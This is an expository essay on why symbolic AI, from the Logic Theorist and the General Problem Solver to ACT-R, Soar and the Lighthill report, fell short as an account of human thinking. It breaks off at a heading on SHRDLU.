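# Why symbolic AI failed to explain human thinking, and whether its failure shows that the brain is enormously complex

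## What did symbolic AI claim about human thinking?

Symbolic AI is an approach to artificial intelligence in which people write the symbols, rules and search methods that a program uses. It took shape in the mid-1950s, largely through the work of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, and it led the field until the 1980s. Its founders hoped to build machines that could handle the range of problems people handle, and to explain how people do it. They meant the working program to be the explanation. Neither hope was fulfilled in the way they expected, and the most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which acquire most of their abilities through training. Researchers still disagree about why symbolic AI fell short. Symbols and rules may have been the wrong basis for a mind, the programs may have lacked experience to learn from, or the brain may be too complex for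 any simple program to capture.

### Symbols, rules and search

In symbolic AI, a symbol is a physical pattern that stands for something and that a machine can copy, compare and combine with other patterns. The string CUP in a computer's memory can be a symbol. Symbols in a particular arrangement form a symbol structure, such as (ON CUP TABLE), which differs from (ON TABLE CUP) even though the parts are the same. Newell and Simon (1975) defined "stands for" precisely in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A structure designates an object if a system that has the structure can use it to affect the object, or can behave in ways that depend on the object. Some structures designate processes, and a system interprets such a structure by carrying out the process. Such a machine can therefore keep instructions in the same memory as facts and rewrite both.

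Many symbolic programs store their know-how as production rules, instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that". A medical program might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". The program compares the conditions of all its rules with the contents of its memory and applies a rule that matches. This changes the memory, which lets other rules match. By 1972 Newell and Simon had "a strong premonition" that human thinking is organised this way, in a passage quoted by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. The psychologist John Anderson built a theory of skill on the idea. In *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993), he compared the role of the production rule to that of the stimulus-response bond in earlier theories of learning.

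Rules alone do not determine what to do next, so the programme relied on search. Newell and Simon held that stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. In chess the test is easy, since anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. But nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so a player has to try out legal moves and judge where they lead. The possibilities multiply quickly. With $b$ options at each step, looking $d$ steps ahead means examining up to $b^d$ sequences, and thirty options over six steps already give 729 million. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to skip most of the possibilities, at the risk of skipping the right one. Newell and Simon thought that intelligence in any system with limited resources consists of "making wise choices of what to do next".

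### The Logic Theorist

In 1956, the Logic Theorist program applied these ideas to the search for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, judged this task about as difficult as high-school geometry. The program ran on the JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation that performed about 15,000 operations a second.

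The program had four methods, and it mostly worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. In substitution, it searched for a known theorem that became the target when some expression replaced a variable throughout. In detachment, it searched for a known theorem "A implies B" in which B was the target, and then tried to prove A. The other two methods applied to targets of the form "A implies C". Forward chaining started from a known theorem "A implies B" and left "B implies C" to prove, while backward chaining started from a known "B implies C" and left "A implies B".

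Its proof of the theorem "p implies p" shows how it worked. Substitution failed because no stored theorem was similar enough. Detachment produced the subproblem "prove p", which was a dead end because p can stand for any statement, including a false one. Forward chaining then found the stored theorem "p implies (p or p)". That left "(p or p) implies p" to prove, which is an axiom, so the proof was complete.

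In the main experiment, the three researchers gave the program the first 52 theorems of the treatise's second chapter, in order, and let it keep each theorem it proved for later use. It proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The researchers estimated that an exhaustive search would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in minutes. Much of the saving came from a quick similarity test, which limited substitution attempts to about a tenth of the stored theorems.

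The program relied heavily on earlier results. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had all the preceding theorems in memory, but failed when it had only the axioms. When the researchers added one helpful theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. People also do better on a hard problem after solving the easier ones that lead up to it, and Newell and colleagues counted this among several similarities between the program and a human solver.

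Newell and his colleagues argued that their program was a theory of human problem solving, not an analogy to it, just as a differential equation is a theory of the circuit it describes. This claim set their research apart from ordinary engineering. Their theory described information processes, not neurons, and they left it to another science to find out how the brain carries out those processes. They expected their account to hold however complex the brain turned out to be, much as a description of a chess program can be correct without mentioning transistors.

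Newell, Shaw and Simon's evidence was weaker than their claim. They acknowledged that they had written the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data. Their main argument was that the program did find proofs, while no rival theory in psychology had specified a mechanism that could. They recognized that two systems can do the same thing by different means, but argued that a mechanism shown to work still deserves more credit than one nobody has specified. That is a fair reason to prefer their theory to the vaguer ones of 1958, but it does little to show that people prove theorems this way. Closer comparisons with human subjects came only with later programs.

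### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist could only do logic. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that would separate the method of solving problems from the subject matter. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958. GPS drew on psychology more directly than the Logic Theorist had, since many of its mechanisms came from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems.

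The core of GPS is means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal and picks out a difference between them. It then looks up an operator, an action that reduces that kind of difference. If a precondition of the operator does not hold, the program makes that precondition a new goal and starts again. Newell and Simon illustrated this with the example of a parent who has to get a child to nursery school, which Spector reproduces in *Planning*:

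1. The child is at home and should be at school. The difference is one of distance, and a car changes distance.
2. The car does not work. What it lacks is a good battery, so getting one becomes the new goal.
3. A repair shop has batteries and could install one, but the people there do not know that the parent needs it. The difference is now one of communication.
4. A telephone allows communication, and the parent can use one right away.

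The steps are then carried out in reverse order: telephone the shop, have the battery replaced, drive to school. The plan came from general knowledge about what each action changes, not from a rule written for getting children to school when the car has broken down. This is why the method looked like real thinking.

*General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a set of teaching notes, turns the example into a small program with six operators, each listed with its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. For example, "Give shop money" requires that the parent has money, and afterwards the parent no longer has it. The program combines the operators correctly. But if the parent also wants to end the day with money, and this goal comes first in the list, the program finds it already satisfied, moves on, spends the money at the shop and never checks the first goal again. This fault is in the simplified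 version, and the original GPS may not have had it. Both versions, however, depend on a person to decide in advance which differences count and which actions reduce them.

### The forecasts

In 1957 Simon told a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn and create". He said the range of problems they could handle would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", it matched the range to which people had applied their minds. In the published text of the talk, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it from competing), discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs,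 or of qualitative statements about what such programs are like. Simon went further in 1965, predicting in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to this wording at once, calling it irresponsible to apply words such as "think" and "learn" to machines without carefully stating what they meant in that context. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that they used the words exactly as people use them to describe human behaviour. Simon still held this view decades later, when he objected to Gigerenzer and Goldstein calling the mind-as-computer idea a metaphor. He regarded programs that simulate thought as theories in the same full sense as those of physics.

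The chess forecast came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The forecast about psychology matters most here, and its record is mixed. In 1975 Newell and Simon reported that symbol-manipulation models dominated research on problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory. Those areas make up a good part of cognitive psychology, but far from most of psychology. Progress during the forecast's ten years was slow. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was a natural home for the new approach, yet as late as 1969 it ran no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, of which 56 were spent on debugging and maintenance.

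Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that psychologists began to accept the idea that the mind is a computer only once they had their own computers, from the late 1970s. Simon agreed with their explanation of the delay. If they are right, the early resistance and later enthusiasm are weak evidence about whether the theory was true, since both depended heavily on who had access to a computer.

### Networks that learn

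Symbolic AI had a rival from the start. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two camps in the 1950s. One used the computer to manipulate symbols that represent the world, took problem solving as its model of intelligence and drew on logic. The other used the computer to imitate networks of neurons, took learning as its model and drew on statistics. The second camp started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 suggestion that a mass of neurons could learn if the connection between two neurons grew stronger when both were active at the same time.

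Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, of the late 1950s, was the best-known machine of this kind. In its simplest form it has a row of inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and one output unit. Every input reaches the output through a connection with a number attached, its weight. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Training consists of showing the machine examples together with the right answers. After a correct answer nothing changes. If the unit stayed off when it should have come on, every connection from an active input gets slightly stronger, and if it came on wrongly, those connections get slightly weaker. In symbols, each weight $w_i$ becomes

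$$w_i + \eta\,(t - y)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $y$ the machine's answer, $t$ the right answer and $\eta$ a small step size. Suppose that the threshold is 0.5, the step 0.1, and the one active input has a weight of 0.2 when the unit ought to come on. Four corrections raise the weight to 0.6, and the machine now answers correctly. No person has written down a rule for the pattern; what the machine has learned lies in the weights. Modern networks have many layers of such units, with a smoother response than on or off, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, so that training can adjust all of them.

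Rosenblatt's claims were as bold as Simon's. By 1959 he was describing the perceptron as a machine capable of original ideas, but by 1970 his line of research had shrunk to a few poorly funded projects. The usual explanation is a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran a laboratory devoted to symbolic methods. They proved that a single-layer perceptron cannot tell whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even without an impractical amount of machinery. The proof did not cover networks with several layers, but the book gave many readers the impression that it had settled the matter.

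Dreyfus and Dreyfus add a less obvious reason. Symbolic programs were proving theorems, which people find hard, while perceptrons needed a lot of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, which people find easy. It was natural to infer that symbolic AI was closer to intelligence. That inference depended on an assumption, still untested in the 1960s, that reasoning is the important part of thinking and that recognising patterns is a separate and lesser skill.

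### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In 1975, Newell and Simon stated the general claim behind this work: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is any machine that builds and transforms symbol structures in the sense already described. They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour with the same scope as human behaviour, suited to the system's ends in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented the claim as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease, a brief statement that set the terms for a whole science.

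The sentence contains two claims. Sufficiency means that any large enough symbol system can be organised further to become generally intelligent. Necessity means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, when analysed, to be a symbol system. Since people are generally intelligent, necessity implies that they think by manipulating symbols. Newell and Simon expected AI to test sufficiency by building programs, and psychology to test necessity by checking whether such programs explain what people do. They also counted the lack of any well-specified rival theory as evidence, but this was weak support even in 1975, because a rival could still appear later.

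Both claims are ambiguous, and how we read them affects what counts as failure. Given enough time and memory, a symbol system can carry out any computation that any computer can, including simulating a neural network. If the sufficiency claim means only this, it is nearly trivial, and no number of disappointing programs could count against it. Newell and Simon meant a stronger claim, which they supported with the successes of actual symbolic programs. Rosenbloom (2023) argues in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* that this support has weakened, because methods that calculate with quantities now do better on so many tasks, and that only the nearly trivial version still holds.

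One generally intelligent machine that was not a symbol system would refute the claim that general intelligence requires one, but people might still think in symbols. Rosenbloom tries to save a version of the hypothesis by treating the units of a neural network, with their numerical activations, as "hybrid" symbols. But if a unit with a number attached counts as a symbol, the perceptron was also a kind of symbol system, and the hypothesis no longer distinguishes the two camps of the 1950s.

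### The name GOFAI, and two kinds of failure

The philosopher John Haugeland coined the phrase "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. He attributed two convictions to it: that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, sometimes unconsciously, and that such thinking amounts to the automatic manipulation of symbols inside the head. Many writers now use GOFAI as another name for symbolic or classical AI, but they disagree about what it covers. Haugeland meant programs that aim at general intelligence using symbols alone, which excludes specialised tools and systems that combine symbols with neural networks. Others apply the label to any program that follows explicit instructions. The AI researcher Drew McDermott rejected the category as a myth.

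People who say that symbolic AI failed may mean that it failed to build general intelligence, or that it failed to explain human thought. Evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for the other. Deep Blue examined some 200 million chess positions a second and played better than any person, but it revealed almost nothing about how people play, because no human player considers more than a tiny fraction of that many positions. Conversely, a program might reproduce the pauses and mistakes of students solving one sort of puzzle, and so explain something about those students, while being useless for everything else.

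Newell took both shortcomings seriously. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), after the first burst of programs he turned to the inflexibilities that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind, and he worked on these until his death in 1992.

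## How well did symbolic programs match human behaviour?

The Logic Theorist showed that a program could find proofs, but not that people find them in the same way. In their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving*, published a year before their book of the same title, Simon and Newell compared thinking to a conjuring trick. A spectator who can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat still doesn't know how it got there. To find out whether a program worked the way people do, Simon and Newell needed a record of the steps people take.

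### Thinking aloud

Psychologists in 1950 mostly measured how many problems people solved and how long they took. Newell and Simon instead asked people to say whatever went through their minds as they worked, and taped them. They treated the talk as behaviour, much like eye movements, and did not ask people for theories about thinking. Ohlsson, who trained in the method at Carnegie Mellon University, describes four steps in *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012). First, the researcher works out from the transcript which facts the person keeps track of, what they take the goal to be, and which moves they consider. Newell and Simon called this the person's problem space. Second, the researcher reads each remark as the result of a move, which gives a path through the space. Third, the researcher looks for regularities. If the person made a certain move at five points, for example, whatever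 those points have in common becomes the condition of a production rule. Finally, the researcher runs the rules as a program and compares its path with the person's.

The standard was high. "A good theory of how humans create novels will create novels", Newell and Simon wrote in 1972, in a passage that the textbook chapter *Protocol Analysis* reproduces. Their best-known case was humbler, a sum in which each letter stands for a different digit:

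```
   DONALD
 + GERALD
 --------
   ROBERT
```

The solver knows only that D is 5. Nine letters and nine digits remain, which can be paired in 9! = 362,880 ways. At five a minute, trying them all would take seven weeks without a break, yet many people finish within ten minutes. They do it by working on whichever column has the fewest unknowns:

1. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over.
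2. The next column is L + L + 1. Whatever L is, that makes R odd.
3. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O again. This works only if E and the incoming carry add up to 0 or 10. T has already taken 0, so E is 9, with a carry of 1 coming in and another going out.
4. The leftmost column is now 5 + G + 1 = R. R is odd and bigger than 6, and E has taken 9, so R is 7 and G is 1.

No step so far has required guessing. A and L can be deduced in the same way, which leaves only 2, 3 and 6 for O, B and N.

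Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, give a simplified version of the model for one person, Subject 3. The problem space has seven kinds of statement, such as "D equals 5", and four operators that derive new statements from old ones. One rule is roughly that a person who has just learned something about a letter finds a column to work on and processes it. When Subject 3 went back over a column, the researchers drew this as a return to an earlier point in a branching diagram of the session.

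In Newell and Simon's 1972 book, fourteen rules reproduced roughly 80 per cent of Subject 3's recorded steps. The analysis of that one twenty-minute session fills 95 pages, and Ohlsson still regards it as the most anyone has achieved in explaining a stream of thought. Fourteen rules are a compact summary of twenty minutes of talk, but Newell and Simon wrote them after studying the transcript. The 80 per cent figure therefore measures how well the rules fit one person's past behaviour, not how well they predict what Subject 3 or anyone else would do next.

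### How much of the match comes from the puzzle

People who solve the puzzle work out the letters' digits in much the same order (T, E, R, A, L, G, then the rest). Simon and Newell pointed out that the arithmetic largely forces this order on anyone who always takes the most constrained column. The match therefore supports a few broad claims about people: they take one step at a time, hold about seven items in short-term memory, and need five to ten seconds to store something new in long-term memory. Beyond that, Simon and Newell wrote, the underlying system "might be almost anything". People who adapt well to a task behave as the task requires, which hides how the underlying system works. So we would learn little about how complicated the brain is even from a perfect match on such puzzles.

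How people think is easier to see where they are inefficient. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves to its end, then return to the position on the board and start another. MATER, a program for finding checkmates, searched more efficiently by keeping a list of promising positions and moving among them. Simon and Newell had a good explanation for why people do not search this way: people would have to keep the list in their heads. The theory therefore accounts for an inefficiency that comes from the limits of human memory rather than from chess.

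Researchers struggled to generalise from individual cases. In one of Ohlsson's reasoning problems, about the order of coloured blocks in a tower, some people pictured the whole tower while others eliminated the possible answers one by one. Researchers could not average such different methods, so they produced one explanation after another of how a particular person solved a particular problem. The General Problem Solver was meant to supply the common method, but people often did not follow it. James Greeno found in 1974 that people who had to ferry hobbits and orcs across a river worked forwards in short bursts of correct moves, rather than building up the stack of subgoals that means-ends analysis calls for. Analysing a single solution could also take 10 to 30 hours, which deterred researchers. By 2012 Ohlsson knew of nobody who had recently published a full analysis of this kind.

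Critics also complained that the theory explains how people search a problem space but not how they arrive at one. Suppose that 109 players enter a knockout tennis tournament and the organiser wants the draw with the fewest matches. There are far too many possible draws to search. But each match eliminates one player and 108 must be eliminated, so every draw takes 108 matches. The only hard part is thinking of the problem in this second way. Simon and Newell conceded that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers about where a problem space comes from. They replied that search still matters, since people who have solved one chess problem do not find the next one trivial. That is true, but it leaves a large part of problem solving unexplained.

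### Chess memory

In 1973 William Chase and Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, who then rebuilt them from memory. With positions from real games, containing about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only three or four correctly, so the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and hold a few chunks in short-term memory where a beginner holds a few pieces. The players set pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, which fitted this explanation. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin then wrote a program that stored such patterns, and estimated from its performance that a master knows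 between 10,000 and 100,000 of them.

The main result has held up well, although later studies found that masters also have a small advantage on random boards, as one would expect if a few familiar groups turn up by chance. Newell (1972), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, told Chase and Simon that they had explained why masters remember positions, but not yet why they play better. A natural theory was that each pattern brings a good move to mind. To test it, somebody would have to build a program that chose moves this way and see how well it played, but Deep Blue worked quite differently.

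### Predicting time to a fraction of a second

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) had said that a program could predict how long each problem would take a person, up to a constant factor. Their own programs seldom came close to doing this, but later models did. One reason the early programs fell short, Anderson argued, is that rules and search alone cannot explain why people vary from one attempt to the next or get faster with practice, so he gave each item in memory a strength. His theory, ACT, grew into the cognitive architecture ACT-R, a fixed set of memories and processes that researchers use to build models of many tasks.

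Its standard example is the fan effect, which Anderson reported in 1974. People memorised sentences such as "A hippie is in the park", and then had to say whether a test sentence was one they had learned. Some of the people and places appeared in one sentence, others in two or three. When person and place each appeared only once, recognition took 1.11 seconds. When each appeared in three sentences it took 1.36 seconds. The more facts people attach to a cue, the more slowly they retrieve any one of them. ACT-R expresses this as

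$$A = B + \sum_j W_j\,(S - \ln f_j), \qquad T = F e^{-A}$$

Here $A$ is the activation of the stored fact and $T$ the time needed to retrieve it. The base level $B$ rises with practice and falls with disuse. Each cue $j$ in the test sentence gets a share of attention $W_j$, and $f_j$ is the number of facts attached to it. $S$ and $F$ are constants. If "hippie", "in" and "park" share attention equally, each $W_j$ is one third. Raising $f$ from 1 to 3 for both person and place then lowers $A$ by $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3$, or about 0.73, which roughly doubles $T$. A retrieval that took 0.23 seconds now takes 0.48, and Anderson measured this extra quarter of a second. The modeller has to choose the 0.23 to fit the data. The equation's use in models of list learning and mental arithmetic is stronger evidence for it.

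A few simple constants can predict roughly how many words a person can hold in short-term memory. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon combined three measurements from separate experiments: short-term memory lasts about 2 seconds without rehearsal, fetching a familiar word takes about 300 milliseconds, and pronouncing a syllable takes about 80 milliseconds. A person should therefore be able to hold $C$ words with $S$ syllables in all (here $S$ is a count, not Anderson's constant) as long as $300C + 80S$ is no more than 2,000. That gives about five one-syllable words but fewer than four three-syllable words.

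Wayne Gray, Bonnie John and Michael Atwood tested this kind of reasoning in the early 1990s, when the telephone company NYNEX planned to buy new workstations for its operators. They listed every glance, decision and keystroke in typical calls, gave each a standard duration, and predicted that calls would take a few per cent longer on the new machines, even though these needed fewer keystrokes. Operators had made the extra keystrokes on the old machines while waiting for the customer, so removing them saved no time. A four-month field trial confirmed the prediction. This is better evidence than any match to a transcript, because the prediction was made before the trial and most people at the company expected the opposite.

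### Logic and definitions

One of the best-known mismatches between symbolic AI and human behaviour comes from a logic puzzle, even though reasoning should have been easy for symbolic AI to model. In 1966 the British psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4, and fewer than one in ten get it right.

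In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to play a police officer checking the rule "if a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19". Nearly three-quarters correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none of the participants solved a version of the problem with letters and numbers. The two versions have the same logical form, so a program that reasons by form alone would do equally well on both.

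The results on Wason's selection task count heavily against the idea that people run a general logic, but less against production rules. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people have a rule for permissions: if an action has a precondition, check those who take the action and those who fail to meet the precondition. When they described the task as enforcing a permission, without any familiar content, about 60 per cent of people solved it, against about 20 per cent for the standard version. Such a rule is easy to program, and Newell and Simon had never taken logic as their model of the mind, unlike John McCarthy, another founder of the field. But the explanation is less general, because a mind with separate rules for permissions, promises and threats needs many rules, and researchers have to explain where they come from.

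The symbolic account of categories was harder to repair. On the traditional view, a concept is a definition, so a thing is a bird if and only if it meets certain conditions. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch asked students to rate how good an example of a category various things were. They largely agreed that robins were excellent examples of birds and penguins were poor ones. People were also quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is. A list of conditions doesn't explain either result.

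Typicality ratings alone do not prove that category membership comes in degrees. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 a better odd number than 447, while agreeing that a number is either odd or not. But Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg had already shown that some category boundaries are blurred. Their subjects split almost evenly on whether a stroke is a disease, and many had changed their minds a month later. A symbolic program can imitate this by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights, but this is the same calculation a perceptron performs, and the written rule then contributes little to the result.

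### The hundred-step argument

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made a different objection in 1982, based on the speed of neurons. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. A person can recognise a face or understand a word in about half a second, which leaves time for about a hundred steps in sequence at 5 milliseconds each. AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for much poorer results. Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do an enormous amount of work in parallel at every step.

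The argument limits how many steps can follow one another, but not the total amount of computation, and it does not rule out symbols. A single step could compare a scene with thousands of stored patterns at once. The argument does count against Simon and Newell's 1971 claim that perception could be serial beyond the first stages of seeing and hearing. By 1992 Simon had partly conceded this. He wrote that the network of neurons works largely in parallel, and that thought looks serial only at the scale of hundreds of milliseconds, where attention is the bottleneck. He left open whether processing between those two scales is serial or parallel. Soar and ACT-R use a similar compromise, comparing all their rules with memory at once but choosing one main action at a time. In ACT-R a rule takes 50 milliseconds to fire, so ten can fire in sequence in half a second. Ten rules could plausibly be enough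 to decide what to do about a face, but some other process would have to recognise it.

### Can a program fit anything?

A program has many adjustable parts. If it fails to match a person, its author can add rules, and with enough rules it will match anybody. Simon replied that a transcript contains a great many data points, and that a theory deserves confidence when they far outnumber its adjustable parts, though he admitted that he had no precise way to count them. Ohlsson, once a practitioner, came to think that fitting a theory to every step one person takes overfits it to "local and largely meaningless variations". Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit means little unless the theory rules out results that might well have occurred. The telephone forecast passes that test, but the 80 per cent figure for Subject 3 does not clearly pass it.

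Newell's own worry was about psychology as a whole. In his 1972 talk he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were asking about them, such as whether processing is serial or parallel. The questions never seemed to get settled. Researchers had published hundreds of papers in 18 years on one effect, which concerned how people report words played to both ears at once, and had just proposed another explanation for it. "Matters simply become muddier and muddier", Newell said. He also warned against averaging people who use different methods, because the average may not describe any of them. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon disliked the talk, and it led to the pair's only public disagreement in 35 years of working together.

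Newell responded by making one program do many tasks. If a modeller adjusts a memory or a time constant to fit one experiment, the change then applies to all the others. *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, by Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, defines the architecture as the fixed structure within which the mind's processing takes place. Their architecture was Soar, which Newell proposed in 1990 as a candidate unified theory of cognition. In Soar, rules that match the current situation propose operators and assign preferences among them, and a fixed procedure selects one. If the preferences do not determine a choice, Soar reaches an impasse. It then sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse, searches, and stores the result as a new rule so that the same impasse does not recur. The same mechanism thus covers both problem solving and the speed-up that comes with practice.

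Architectures such as ACT-R and Soar limit how freely a modeller can fit the data, but only partly. Dario Salvucci combined an ACT-R model of driving with one of dialling a phone and, without adjusting them to each other, predicted that dialling by hand would disturb steering more than dialling by voice. That left him little room to fit the answer. But the modeller still writes the rules for each task, and those rules produce most of the behaviour. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice complained in 1995 that it was hard to tell which parts of Soar were psychological theory and which were there to make the program run. Another drawback, Ohlsson notes, is that once researchers looked for generality in the architecture, they largely stopped studying how people solve hard problems, which was the field's original question.

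ACT-R and Soar are both still in use in 2025–26, but neither has become the common theory that Newell wanted. Psychologists and engineers use ACT-R mainly to model memory, learning and multitasking. A few neural networks trained on records of human choices now compete with such models at prediction. People use Soar largely to build agents. In recent work by James Kirk, Robert Wray and John Laird, a Soar agent gets candidate steps for household tasks from a large language model, which supplies knowledge that people once had to write by hand. The agent then checks the steps against its situation and learns from those that pass.

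### Simon's defence, and what it covers

Simon never accepted that the programme had failed as psychology. "How people solve problems is no great mystery", he told the American Psychological Society in 1991. He claimed that psychologists knew more about the mind than geophysicists knew about the movement of continents. He thought people discount this knowledge partly because so much of it is familiar from everyday life. He attributed much of what others call intuition to recognition, in which a cue brings stored information to mind and the expert cannot say how. A doctor who sees a diagnosis at a glance and a chess master who plays twenty opponents at once both rely largely on recognition.

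Simon's claim has good support for puzzles, chess positions and practised routines. These tasks have a clear goal and a limited set of moves, and the relevant knowledge is small enough to write down. The claim was far too strong for language. One of his examples was ZBIE, a program from the early 1970s that learned words and grammar from simple sentences paired with diagrams, such as one of a dog chasing a cat. Simon held that it really understood its sentences. Even if it did, it could say far less than a three-year-old can. The programs also left graded concepts, fast perception and how people first find a way of looking at a problem largely unexplained.

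To the charge that his theories could not predict what people do outside the laboratory, Simon replied that predicting how people will solve a problem requires knowing what they already have in memory, just as predicting where the moon will be tomorrow requires knowing where it is tonight. The comparison is fair, but it shows how much the laboratory tasks left out. The moon's starting conditions are a position and a velocity. For a cook deciding what to make for dinner, Simon's own example, the starting conditions include the contents of the refrigerator, her favourite recipes and everything else she knows that might affect her choice.

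## Why did puzzle-solving methods fail in everyday situations?

A symbolic program that had to decide what to make for dinner, like Simon's cook, would have to search an enormous number of possible plans, a problem called the combinatorial explosion. It would also have to determine what each step changes and what it leaves unchanged, which is the frame problem. Neither problem is serious in a letter puzzle, where there are few choices and nothing changes unless the solver changes it.

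### The combinatorial explosion

In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves, and a typical game lasts about 80 turns, counting both sides. The number of possible lines of play is therefore roughly

$$35^{80} = 10^{80 \times \log_{10} 35} \approx 10^{80 \times 1.544} \approx 10^{123}$$

A computer checking a trillion lines a second since the Big Bang would have examined fewer than $10^{30}$. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two turns further ahead in the same time, because two extra turns multiply the work by $35^2$, or 1,225.

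Rules of thumb reduce the search far more. Looking six turns ahead and trying every move requires examining $35^6$ lines, or about 1.8 billion. If a rule of thumb picks out the three most promising moves at each turn, only 729 lines remain. But three moves a turn over a whole game still give about $10^{38}$ lines, so a program also has to stop after a few turns and estimate who is winning. Counting the pieces on each side gives a rough but useful estimate.

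Everyday problems are harder in both respects. Suppose a person has fifty objects within reach and can do ten things with each. That makes 500 options at every step, and five steps give about 31 trillion sequences, compared with 53 million for five turns of chess. The real number is unknown, because nobody can list everything a person might do with an object such as a spoon. Everyday life also has no simple measure of progress like the count of pieces in chess. Picking up a newspaper brings someone closer to fixing a wobbling table only if they know that folded paper can fill the gap under a leg. A good heuristic for this problem depends on common-sense knowledge, which the Cyc project later tried to write down by hand.

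### Lighthill's verdict and McCarthy's reply

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill for an independent opinion on AI research because it had to decide how much of it to fund. Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in the field, and he spent two months preparing his survey. The council published it with replies from four other scientists in a collection known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

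Lighthill found respectable work on automation and on computer models of the nervous system, but he was scathing about the research on robots and general problem solvers that was supposed to connect the two. He thought the disappointment came mainly from researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows much faster than the number of items. Programs did well only when people had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one kind of problem. DENDRAL, for example, could work out the structure of molecules from mass spectra because people had studied in detail how the two are related. The best chess programs played like experienced club amateurs, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had devised their method of scoring positions, writing that "the intelligence contribution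 is human". British universities and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics are by definition devices for reducing it. He admitted that some researchers had briefly expected too much from general heuristics for proving theorems. He also thought Lighthill had misunderstood why chess programs made mistakes. They usually failed to examine the right line of moves, and seldom misjudged the position at the end of a line, so the rules for choosing lines mattered more than the scoring. McCarthy's main complaint was that Lighthill had overlooked the field's central problem of how to represent knowledge of the world in a program.

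McCarthy's reply doesn't refute most of Lighthill's description, since knowing about an obstacle is different from having a way around it. But Lighthill took the argument too far. He believed the explosion would also prevent programs that learn from recognising more than tiny spoken vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and he thought reading handwriting was completely out of reach. Neural networks now routinely recognise large spoken vocabularies and read handwriting. The explosion stops programs that have to work through the combinations, and a trained network mostly avoids doing so.

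### SHRDLU and the microworlds

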